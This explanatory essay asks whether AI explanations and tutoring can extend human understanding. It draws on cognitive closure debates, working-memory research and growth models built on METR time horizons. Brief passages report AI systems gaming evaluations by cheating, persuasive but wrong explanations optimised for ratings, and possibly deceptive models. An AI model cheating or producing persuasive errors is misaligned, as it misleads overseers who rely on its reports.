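# Can AI-generated explanations and representations carry human understanding past its cognitive limits?

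## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

AI systems now produce more reasoning than people can read, and some of it is very hard to follow. They can also explain ideas by inventing notations, drawing pictures, writing summaries and teaching lessons tailored to one person. Researchers disagree about how far such help can extend human understanding.

A proof from October 2026 shows both the difficulty and the proposed remedy. It settles the unique games conjecture, which concerns puzzles where many constraints have to hold at once. By the rough account in Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), even a poor approximate answer to one such puzzle can be extremely hard to find. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the proof, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that month's results, and a computer has checked it. But a day after the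 release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had understood it. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what guarantees came with one component of the construction, and Astra put together an answer from claims scattered all over the paper.

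The checking software was Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A mathematician or an AI system rewrites the argument as code, and Lean accepts it only if each inference follows from the ones before. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this spares researchers much of the repeated manual checking they used to do. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the AI-found proof of that hypothesis, but left explaining the proof's ideas to future work.

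### What is fixed in people, and what can grow

Working memory is the few items a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put its usual capacity at three or four items or well-learned chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern stored in long-term memory that takes up only one place in working memory. The letters C, I, A, I, B, M are six items for someone who doesn't know the acronyms CIA and IBM, and two for someone who does. They explain this with the idea of a pointer, borrowed from computer science. In their account, working memory holds only a pointer, something like an address, to information in long-term memory, so a large chunk takes up no more room than a small one.

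They cite experiments by Chen and Cowan that mostly support this. When people couldn't rehearse silently, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a learned pair of words. But when they could rehearse and had to recall the exact order, eight single words and four learned pairs were about equally hard. This looks like a limit on the number of words that chunking didn't relieve, probably because of the time it takes to rehearse them. The psychologist George Miller's older figure was nearer seven than four, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing dispute over how to define and measure the limited resource. The exact figure hardly matters for a proof with hundreds of interacting parts.

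The same limit slows learning. In the experiments reported in *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults*, people who had to hold more items at once later retrieved fewer of them from long-term memory, and this was equally true of adults and children. Reading speed, hours of practice and lifespan also limit how much a person can learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for fifty years, without stopping to think, would read about two billion words.

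Stored knowledge, however, can keep growing for decades. Each new chunk lets the same three or four places hold more, which is how chess masters and trained memorizers of digits outdo novices in their own specialty. People also divide labor, so a field can use results that no single member has worked through. They also build tools, including external representations, which are notations, diagrams, models or displays outside the head that carry part of the work of thinking. In long multiplication, for example, the page holds the partial products while the person attends to a couple of digits at a time.

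Distillation means reworking a result into a form that others can learn with much less effort. (In AI engineering, the word instead means training a small model on a large model's output.) The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes its slowest stage, in which a field restates a result in its natural generality, gives it "its right proof rather than its first proof" and absorbs it into textbooks. Tao considers this the most valuable part of mathematical problem solving. He also thinks it is the part that AI tools are least able to speed up, because it depends on broad agreement among people. He was writing in August 2026, before that autumn's wave of AI proofs, but this reason has little to do with how good the tools are.

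### Understanding and its imitations

Understanding, in the sense that matters here, is a grasp of why something holds, shown by using it correctly on new cases without help.

A person can know that a claim is true without understanding why. Anyone who trusts Lean now knows that the unique games conjecture is true and can build on it, even with no idea why it holds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and gain insight from. The distinction between those arguments and ones that only establish a result is real. But restricting the word this way seems unhelpful, since a machine-checked theorem is proved whether or not anyone gains insight from the argument.

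Correct prediction isn't enough for understanding either. A sailor with a good tide table can predict high water to within minutes without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. But the sailor couldn't use the table to work out what the tides would do if the Moon were twice as far away.

The feeling of understanding is harder to guard against, because a person who has it cannot tell from the inside whether it is deserved. Tao gives a reason to expect more of it from AI-polished text. In a proof written by a person, the parts that gave the author trouble usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI polishing can remove them and leave a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". This is one expert's observation, and he offers no experiment for it. If he is right, readers of the smoother text should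 report more understanding than they can demonstrate, which experiments can check.

A transfer test checks understanding by measuring what a person can do alone, on new material, once the explanation is gone. For the unique games proof, one might ask a researcher who has spent a week with an AI tutor to adapt the construction to another problem without the tutor. Tao proposes something looser for mathematicians. He suggests that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain remains incomplete even after formal verification. Such a talk comes fairly close to a transfer test if the audience asks hard questions, but without them a rehearsed talk could be mostly recitation.

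"Without help" means without the AI. Pencil and paper are allowed, since an engineer who uses them still understands bridges. The condition is necessary for someone who has to judge whether the AI is right, because that person can't rely on the AI for that judgment. Someone who only needs the answer can fairly object to the condition, since the AI will usually be available.

### The help on offer, and two ways it could fail

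Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) set out an optimistic program in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to hold a long conversation with a person, work out what that person knows and misunderstands, and teach accordingly, often without waiting for a question. They aim to help people understand the AI models themselves, but the method would apply equally to an AI-written proof.

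Part of the program is new vocabulary, a modest form of personalized notation, which means symbols or words made for ideas that a person's existing language handles badly. Kim and colleagues point to work that adds a word to a model's vocabulary. For instance, "machine good" names the model's own notion of a good answer, so the person can ask about it. This can be seen as an attempt to give people ready-made chunks. But a new word becomes a chunk only after the learner has met enough cases for the pattern behind it to settle into long-term memory, and that takes practice time, one of the resources in fixed supply.

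Visualization displays relations that a reader would otherwise have to hold in mind. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Casey Dunn (2026) had the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive site for lay readers about the function at the center of that hypothesis. The function is first defined as an infinite sum, and a reader could not hold even ten of its terms in mind at once. One figure draws each term as an arrow, with the arrows laid tip to tail. As the reader drags a point around, the chain of arrows curls in on a single value or, when the point is past a certain line, circles outward without settling on one.

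Tutoring is the form of help most closely fitted to the learner. Kim and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a learner can't quite manage alone but can do with guidance. They imagine a chess tutor that finds this zone for each player and sets puzzles just inside it, teaching one machine concept at a time. The tutor is a thought experiment, and their paper reports no results for it.

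This tailoring makes the division of labor harder, because two people who learned the same theorem through private notations will have trouble discussing it. Kim and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a conversation leaves no common object for people to criticize and agree on. They answer that the model can write a summary report at the end. That probably helps, but it also brings back the problem of writing one text for many different readers.

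Critics have two more serious worries. One is the unverifiable simplification, which is a simplified account that the reader cannot check against the full reasoning. Astra's answer to Moshkovitz is a borderline case. Lean's certificate covers the theorem but not Astra's summary of the paper. Moshkovitz has the training to trace the pieces of the summary back to their sources, though doing so is laborious. Most readers do not, and would have to take the same summary on trust. Software could check some of it, because a guarantee about a component is precise enough to write and check in Lean, but a sentence about why the construction works usually is not.

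The other worry is persuasive error, an explanation that is wrong but convinces people anyway. Tao argues that generative AI is geared toward output that looks satisfactory, which makes it very good at scoring well on a measure without delivering what the measure was meant to track. If people rate explanations by how clear they feel, and developers train models on those ratings, the models will get better at producing that feeling, whether or not the explanations are correct. Personalization could make this worse, because detailed information about what someone finds clear also shows which errors that person will miss.

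Kim and colleagues concede that their method depends on a cooperative model, may miss important behaviors, and may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully. As a partial check, they suggest having the model explain itself while researchers alter its internal workings, then looking for contradictions between its explanation and the alterations' effects. A reader who has only the explanation has no similar check.

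### A larger amount, or faster growth

AI help that works without misleading anyone could improve understanding in two ways. A constant-factor gain multiplies the amount or speed of understanding by a fixed number but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. A growth-rate gain raises that growth rate for as long as the help continues.

Savings accounts behave the same way. Suppose two accounts start with $100 each at 3% interest. The bank doubles the first account's balance once and raises the second account's rate to 6%. The first account stays ahead for 24 years, but after fifty years it holds about $877 and the second holds about $1,842.

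The difference matters so much because the amount of machine reasoning is growing too. Suppose it doubled every year while people kept learning at a steady pace. A tutor that made everyone learn ten times faster would be a remarkable advance in education, but machine reasoning would also grow tenfold in a little over three years, returning the ratio between the two to where it started.

Some argue that better explanations can improve learning only by a constant factor, because they work by removing waste. Once the waste is gone, the learner still has four places in working memory and the same number of hours. Those who expect a growth-rate gain reply that understanding builds on itself, since large chunks are made from smaller ones and a good notation makes the next one easier to devise. They add that the explainers keep improving too. The two sides disagree about whether each thing understood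 makes the next easier to understand, even as the material gets harder. A growth-rate gain might still be too small to keep understanding from falling behind. Tao expects something like this in mathematics if its institutions stay as they are, with AI proofs piling up faster than people can check, write up and digest them.

People who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning can check its work only by trusting some other system. They also cannot direct it, because choosing between two plans requires some understanding of what each would do.

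### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show what follows from an assumption, such as which kinds of help could raise a growth rate at all, but checking whether the assumption holds for actual people requires observation.

Experiments are good at showing cause and effect because the researcher decides who gets the help. Researchers often report the outcome as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If the spread is 10 points, and pupils with a tutor average 65 against 60 for the rest, the effect is 0.5 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average tutored pupil then scores higher than about 69% of the untutored ones. Interpreting an effect size requires knowing what the test was. A score earned while using the AI measures the person and the machine together. A single score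 at the end of a short trial can't distinguish a constant-factor gain from a growth-rate gain, because that takes repeated measurement over a long time. Kim and colleagues add a problem specific to conversational teaching, where the learner's replies steer the explanation, so no two learners get quite the same treatment and results are hard to reproduce.

Cases from science and mathematics can run for years and involve material at the frontier, where the question matters. But they have no comparison group, and someone chose which ones to report. Tao makes this complaint about most of the public evidence on AI in mathematics, saying that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts a result took and how much human help went into it.

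## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding in principle

If the human brain cannot form certain ideas, even the best AI tutor or notation will not enable people to understand them. Philosophers were debating whether such ideas exist long before AI could generate explanations, and they usually start by comparing humans with other animals. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that fully understanding physical reality may require concepts that people are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism.

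### McGinn's cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic, and monkeys presumably to the idea of an electron. McGinn argues that minds, like bodies, are biological products with particular strengths and blind spots. Every evolved mind therefore has concepts it cannot form, including the human mind.

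This argument isn't conclusive as it stands. If "every evolved mind" includes the human mind, the premise assumes the conclusion. If the premise generalizes from other species, it's only as strong as our similarity to those species, and they don't do physics. McGinn's own claim is more cautious. He writes that complete openness "is not guaranteed for human beings and it should not be expected", and he treats the general point as establishing a possibility.

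He illustrates that possibility with an imaginary creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a creature could never form the concept of an atom. It could still watch water boil and wonder why, but it would never find out, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it.

McGinn thinks people are in this position about how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows them their experience but not how it depends on the brain. Looking at the brain reveals only things laid out in space, and nothing of that kind seems able to explain experience. Theories that explain what people observe in the brain will bring in only what those observations require. He adds that much larger frontal lobes wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed their concepts through perception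 and introspection. A mind that formed concepts some other way might find the problem easy.

McGinn's argument is weakest where it relies on what people can imagine. He asks readers to think of any perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness, and expects them to fail. They probably will, but a reader in 1700 would also have failed to imagine the explanation of heredity that biologists later found.

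### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks Rees's suggestion cannot be right. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the superior aliens merely have more speed and memory, he argues, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the aliens have some other advantage that no automation could supply, Rees is proposing a world that can't be explained, which Deutsch considers the same as believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained.

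Deutsch's argument seems to require that any explanation can be written as a finite string of symbols, though he doesn't state this premise in that passage. McGinn could object that no string of symbols gives a person blind from birth the concept of seeing red. But that is a concept of an experience, and a blind physicist can still understand optics. The premise is easy to accept for the reasoning of AI systems, since a proof in Lean is already a finite file.

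The next premise is that a person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any computation. This rests on Alan Turing's description of a simple machine that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules and can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and storage. A person can follow the same rules by hand. Deutsch told the interviewer Naval Ravikant that aliens could have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it". He allows that the claim depends on current physics being right, and there's little reason to dispute it.

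Deutsch concludes from these premises that no explanation is beyond human reach. The charge that denying this amounts to supernaturalism doesn't support his conclusion. McGinn holds that the theory linking brain and consciousness is entirely natural but inaccessible to people, just as electrons are natural but inaccessible to monkeys. Treating "no human can explain it" as equivalent to "it has no explanation" assumes what Deutsch is trying to prove, that people are universal explainers. His argument therefore depends on the step from computing to understanding.

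### The clerk and the billion-step proof

A clerk with a rulebook of legal steps could check a formal proof a billion steps long by hand, as the proof checker Lean does by machine. At one step a second, eight hours a day, every day of the year, this would take about 95 years. A clerk who lived that long and made no mistakes could correctly certify that the theorem holds, but would have no idea what it is about, which assumption the proof mainly depends on, or whether the argument would still work after a small change. The clerk would do no better on a transfer test than before starting.

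One commenter on the Deutsch thread gives a more realistic example. He says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false. But he would not have understood why he was doing them, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he forgot it.

Deutsch could make a better argument than the one the clerk example defeats. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the question has a hardware part and a software part, and he doesn't equate understanding with computing. On this version, an alien's understanding is a process in a physical object, and therefore a program. Because a human brain is a universal computer, it could run that program itself instead of shuffling its symbols on paper, and the person running it would understand.

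This avoids the objection about the clerk, but it proves too much. Deutsch also told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. By that standard, quantum mechanics is within an ape's reach too. People who doubt that apes can understand it aren't denying that an ape could be rebuilt into something that does. The question is whether people can reach every explanation by learning, starting with the minds they have, and Turing's result doesn't answer it. Deutsch believes that humans gained the general ability to explain things in a single jump, though he grants that there is little explanation of how.

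Understanding can also take much less work than computing. Deutsch points out that if a law of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, physicists could still understand the function's properties. The clerk's proof may likewise rest on an idea that can be explained in ten pages, but finding that idea would take something other than checking each line. Some truths, though, may have no explanation much shorter than the full calculation.

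### What tools and other people add

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick take a position between these two. In *The end of science?* (2020), written with the physicist Taner Edis, they argue that McGinn and his allies set limits for an unaided brain and then apply them to people who have instruments, mathematics and colleagues. No one concludes that X-rays are closed to science just because people can't see them with the naked eye.

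Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet physicists now work with curved space-time routinely. Boudry and colleagues credit tools that can be combined without any obvious limit. Even metaphors can build on one another. Isaac Newton made the solar system easier to understand by comparing an orbiting body to a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later pictured the atom as a small solar system.

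Their most useful distinction is between representational access, which means having an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding, which means grasping that theory intuitively. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 32 edges, but they probably can't picture it the way they picture a cube. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already used a similar distinction against McGinn. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, but physicists are baffled by quantum mechanics and still use it to predict experiments extremely well.

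Understanding, as tested by use on new cases, falls somewhere between the two. A geometer who can't visualize a tesseract can still solve unfamiliar problems about it, which seems like understanding enough. But an accurate theory isn't sufficient, since a community can have one that no member could apply without a machine. Many of Boudry and colleagues' examples are of this sort. Climate scientists rely on computers for work that no brain could do, and probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. Boudry and colleagues call this collective understanding. It's a real achievement, but it doesn't show how much any one person can grasp. They accept that some theories may eventually be too hard for anyone to understand.

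Their better evidence on comprehension comes from physics students. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. The beginner is in the same position as the clerk, but some beginners become experts through long exposure and by borrowing pictures, such as ordinary waves, that make the formulas mean something. Boudry and colleagues generalize optimistically from cases like this, arguing that ideas that once seemed incomprehensible tend to become intuitive. However, the history they rely on is selective, because it leaves out explanations that nobody ever managed to form.

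They also place the burden of proof on anyone who declares a mystery permanent, who should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to solving it. This argument works well against McGinn's confident verdict on consciousness. It doesn't apply to the weaker claim that some limits probably exist, since that claim doesn't identify any particular mystery as permanent.

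### Concepts that only machines have

AI makes the old argument more concrete because researchers can now inspect the alien mind it concerns. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers what researchers must assume when they try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. People will already have some of the network's concepts and can learn others with effort, as chess grandmasters have learned a few from a chess program. The worrying ones would be "alien concepts", which affect what the network does but can't be effectively translated into human terms.

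The principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that this remainder is small or empty. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behavior of such an intelligence, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

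The strong form also assumes that people have sufficient time, memory devices, cognitive tools and "good, concise explanations". Assuming sufficient time removes the constraint that matters most in practice. The memory assumption is milder, since notebooks and computers do relieve memory, but they don't hold an idea in mind for the reader. And assuming that concise explanations exist for everything important treats the hard part of the problem as already solved.

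Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. They argue that their field needs the weak form, which is a reason to investigate it but not evidence for it. The answer may also vary by subject. David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, observes that superhuman chess is still chess, and people can mostly follow what the program AlphaZero is doing. Other domains may have no such limit on complexity.

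If the principle holds, Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect "an explosion in human understanding", since any machine knowledge could become human knowledge. But the principle doesn't establish how long that would take.

### Possible, but not in a lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right that no explanation is out of reach, universality doesn't guarantee speed. A universal computer can run any program, but some programs may take longer than anyone has. Deutsch makes this point to Patel with the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Some versions would take longer to solve than the age of the universe.

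An explanation 22 billion words long would take someone reading eight hours a day about 500 years to finish, so it would be accessible in principle but useless in practice. Ten readers could finish it in fifty years by taking a tenth each, but none of them would have read the whole. If an AI system could cut it to a hundredth of its length without losing the point, one person could read it in five years, about as long as a doctorate takes. Shortening it this way would make it useful in practice but wouldn't change whether it is accessible in principle.

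Deutsch argues that any technology that thinks faster than a brain can also be used to speed up the brain. Patel doubts that the speed and memory of brains can be expanded so easily. For now he seems to be right, at least about the part of learning that happens in the head. A laptop makes calculation faster, but it doesn't let its owner hold more items in working memory. Rebuilding the brain might, but that is a different proposal from explaining things better.

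Patel also asked why research productivity seems to have fallen over the past fifty years if there is no limit to what people can explain. Perhaps the easier discoveries have already been made. Deutsch blamed mistakes in academic culture, which people can undo, and added that the lack of a limit doesn't guarantee progress. Boudry and colleagues think it more likely that science will slow down gradually. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance makes the next one harder.

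Deutsch and Planck could agree that nothing is permanently beyond human understanding and still expect very different futures. They disagree about how quickly the effort needed for each new piece of understanding grows, and whether better tools and explanations can reduce it faster than it grows. Similarly, few people doubt that some mathematician could eventually understand the unique games proof. The important questions now are how many months that will take and whether the next such proof will take more or fewer.

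## Models that separate a one-off gain from faster growth

Whether people will need more or fewer months to understand the next machine-written proof depends on how fast several quantities grow. Three simple models are enough to compare these growth rates. Each leaves out almost everything about real learning and makes one assumption about what AI help changes. In these models, that assumption affects the result more than how good the help is at the start.

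### A fixed multiplier buys a fixed delay

Let F(t) be the amount of reasoning that AI systems produce per year at time t. The unit is a page of standard difficulty, so a very hard page counts as several. Suppose the amount starts at F₀ and doubles every d months:

F(t) = F₀ · 2^(t/d)

Without AI help, people absorb c standard pages a year. AI help multiplies this by k, and both c and k are constant. People then understand a share k·c / F(t) of new output, or all of it if that ratio is above one.

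Now pick some share r, say 1%, and work out when people drop to it. Setting k·c / F(t) equal to r and solving for t gives

t = d · log₂(c / (r·F₀)) + d · log₂(k)

Here log₂ counts doublings, so log₂(8) is 3. The first term is the time at which people would have dropped to that share without help. The second term, d · log₂(k), is how long the help delays that drop. It doesn't contain r, so the delay is the same for every share.

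If d is six months, a tutor that doubles human speed postpones any given shortfall by six months. One that makes people ten times faster postpones it by about twenty months, because ten is roughly 3.3 doublings, and one that makes them a hundred times faster postpones it by about forty. If people can only just read everything at the start, they will be following 1% of new output after forty months without help, or after sixty with the tutor that makes them ten times faster.

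The delay is far shorter when measured by the number of unread pages rather than their share of the total. Suppose that at first people read 1,000 pages a year and machines write 1,000. Without the tutor, the number of unread pages is growing by 100,000 a year after about forty months. The tenfold tutor delays that point by about three weeks, because reading 10,000 pages a year instead of 1,000 makes little difference when machines are writing more than 100,000.

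People could also act on F itself. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, the people running it need to limit what goes in. He cites the software project Pi, whose maintainers automatically close code contributions from anyone they don't already trust. This works for a project that can turn contributors away, but it is much harder for a whole field, because other groups can publish the results that one group holds back.

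### Which doubling time to use

The best-known measured doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR would expect the model to complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. With that value of d, doubling human speed would gain a little over four months, and a tenfold speed-up would gain about fourteen, or between eleven and seventeen across the interval. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. At that rate, the tenfold speed-up would have gained 23 months.

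But the time horizon doesn't measure F. METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work is easy to split up. Anyone who wanted to understand all the solutions would still have to read all of them. A company that runs ten times as many copies of a model produces roughly ten times as much to read while the horizon stays the same, so total output could easily double faster than every 129 days. On the other hand, some work takes days to do but minutes to understand, such as finding a bug caused by one wrong character. The horizon is better seen as a rough guide to how big a single piece of machine work can get.

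METR's time horizon also mostly measures one kind of work. The tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the project could do more in that time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags behind coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

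Even within software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not raise difficulty by the same amount each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a human two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

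Measurement error affects the lag formula fairly little, because the formula uses the doubling time rather than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested bias is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

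Cheating by the AI systems is a bigger problem for the newest points on the curve. Metavert reports that METR measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it scored cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. The gap is more than four doublings, or about nineteen months of progress at the measured pace.

Data from inside the AI companies suggest a longer d. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A gap in level alone wouldn't affect the lag formula, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If messy real work is the right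 measure, people have more time than a doubling every 129 days suggests. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, though.

There is also evidence that d is shrinking. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning. If the doubling time for output halved to about 65 days, the tenfold tutor would gain us seven months.

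### Explainers that keep improving

Optimists reject a fixed k, because they expect the explainers to keep improving.

Suppose k doubles every h months, which is a growth-rate gain. If h equals d, the doubling time of output, people's share of new output never falls. If output doubles every six months and k every twelve, the share still falls, but it halves every year instead of every six months.

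However, k can't keep doubling if part of the work of understanding takes a fixed amount of human time. Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, but the total only falls from 60 minutes to 46.

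The same argument applies to a proof. Imagine one that takes a mathematician 100 hours to understand. For 80 of those hours the mathematician hunts for definitions, decodes notation and works out which steps matter, and a good AI explainer could take over nearly all of that. The other 20 go into thinking the idea through and trying it on cases until it sticks, which nobody else can do on the mathematician's behalf. Write s for the share of the time that help can't shorten, here 0.2, and a for the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The new time is s + (1 − s)/a of the old one, so the total speed-up is

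k = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

As a grows without limit, (1 − s)/a approaches zero and k approaches 1/s. If s is 0.2, the limit is five, however good the explainer becomes. If 5% of the time is fixed, the limit is twenty. *The 20x Ceiling*, a blog post that applies Amdahl's law to AI and productivity, takes its title from that figure.

If a and machine output both double every six months, and people can follow everything at the start, the numbers run as follows.

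| Time | Speed-up of the part AI can shorten (a) | Total human speed-up (k) | Share of new output understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 2 years | 16 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 3 years | 64 | 4.7 | 7% |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 4.98 | 0.5% |

The gain in human speed is a constant factor that takes a few years to arrive in full. Speed rises two and a half times in the first year, but by the third year it rises by less than a fifth. Anyone measuring it in the first year would reasonably report a gain in the growth rate.

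In the lag formula, even the maximum fivefold speed-up gives a delay of only 2.3 doubling times, which is fourteen months if output doubles every six months and ten months if it doubles every 129 days. Halving the fixed share raises the limit to tenfold but adds only one more doubling time to the delay.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) gives a first-hand account of this kind of bottleneck. Dynomight considered AI systems toys for mathematics in 2024 but found them astonishing by early 2026, when they often did in minutes what used to take hours. Yet dynomight estimates that overall productivity has risen by only around 50%, because doing mathematics also involves thinking up theorems, writing and reorganizing, and AI is still bad at some of that. Similarly, planes that flew ten times faster wouldn't make a trip from London to Rome nearly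 ten times shorter, because travelers would still have to get to the airport and wait.

By Amdahl's formula, AI would produce a 50% gain if it made a third of the old work almost instantaneous and left the other two-thirds unchanged. The 50% figure is one person's impression, not a timed experiment, but it shows how *a* can be huge while *k* is modest.

The two-thirds could shrink, as dynomight acknowledges, because much of it comes from fitting AI into an old routine. If batteries suddenly cost a hundredth as much, dynomight points out, people would redesign the energy system around them. Mathematicians may likewise find a way of working in which the slow steps mostly disappear. Dynomight expects the step of understanding to remain. As long as "doing math" includes understanding it, there is a limit on how fast a person can do it, no matter how good AI gets. But dynomight also thinks the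 work could go "a lot" faster with a human brain still in the loop. These two claims are compatible, since a limit of five or twenty times would still be well above the present gain of 1.5 times.

The argument applies only to work that can't proceed until someone understands it, and the proof of the unique games conjecture didn't require that. So a human step holds back the whole process only if people insist on keeping it, and the slower it is compared with the other steps, the more tempted they will be to drop it. Dynomight considers whether the human brain could be taken out of the workflow altogether, and answers "Maybe!"

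A better objection to the Amdahl limit is that s can change. The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but a new idea can replace the list. If someone finds a ten-page proof of a theorem that used to need three hundred pages, the reader has less to practice as well as less to decode, and the "fixed" 20 hours might fall to 5. For growth to stay faster, though, such discoveries would have to keep coming at a steady rate, each reducing the hours of thought left by the one before. Those hours seem hardest to reduce when they are spent on practice, especially if people gain a fairly regular amount from each round of it, as some data on learning suggest.

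### When cost grows with the logarithm of size

The work of understanding may not have to grow in proportion to the amount of machine output, as it has so far. For example, a person looking up a name in an alphabetical directory can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat with the other half. This takes about 20 steps for a million names and 21 for two million. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the directory's size, so each doubling adds about one step.

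Suppose understanding works this way for some large machine-built system, such as a body of connected theorems or a big program. That could happen if the system has layers, each summarizing the one beneath it, so that a person can follow a single path down without reading everything. If the system doubles in size every d months and each doubling adds b hours of study, the system grows exponentially but the required study grows only linearly. Someone with H hours a year for study can keep up indefinitely if H is at least b times the number of doublings per year.

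If a doubling happens every six months and b is 100 hours, keeping up takes 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week. If b is 1,000 hours, keeping up takes 2,000 hours a year, which is a full-time job.

In this model, a constant-factor gain can determine whether a person keeps up. If b is 1,000 hours and output doubles every 129 days, keeping up takes about 2,800 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job provides. A tutor that doubles the person's speed reduces this to about 1,400 hours, and the person can then keep up for as long as the pattern holds. When the hours needed were proportional to output, the same tutor let the person keep up for only another 129 days.

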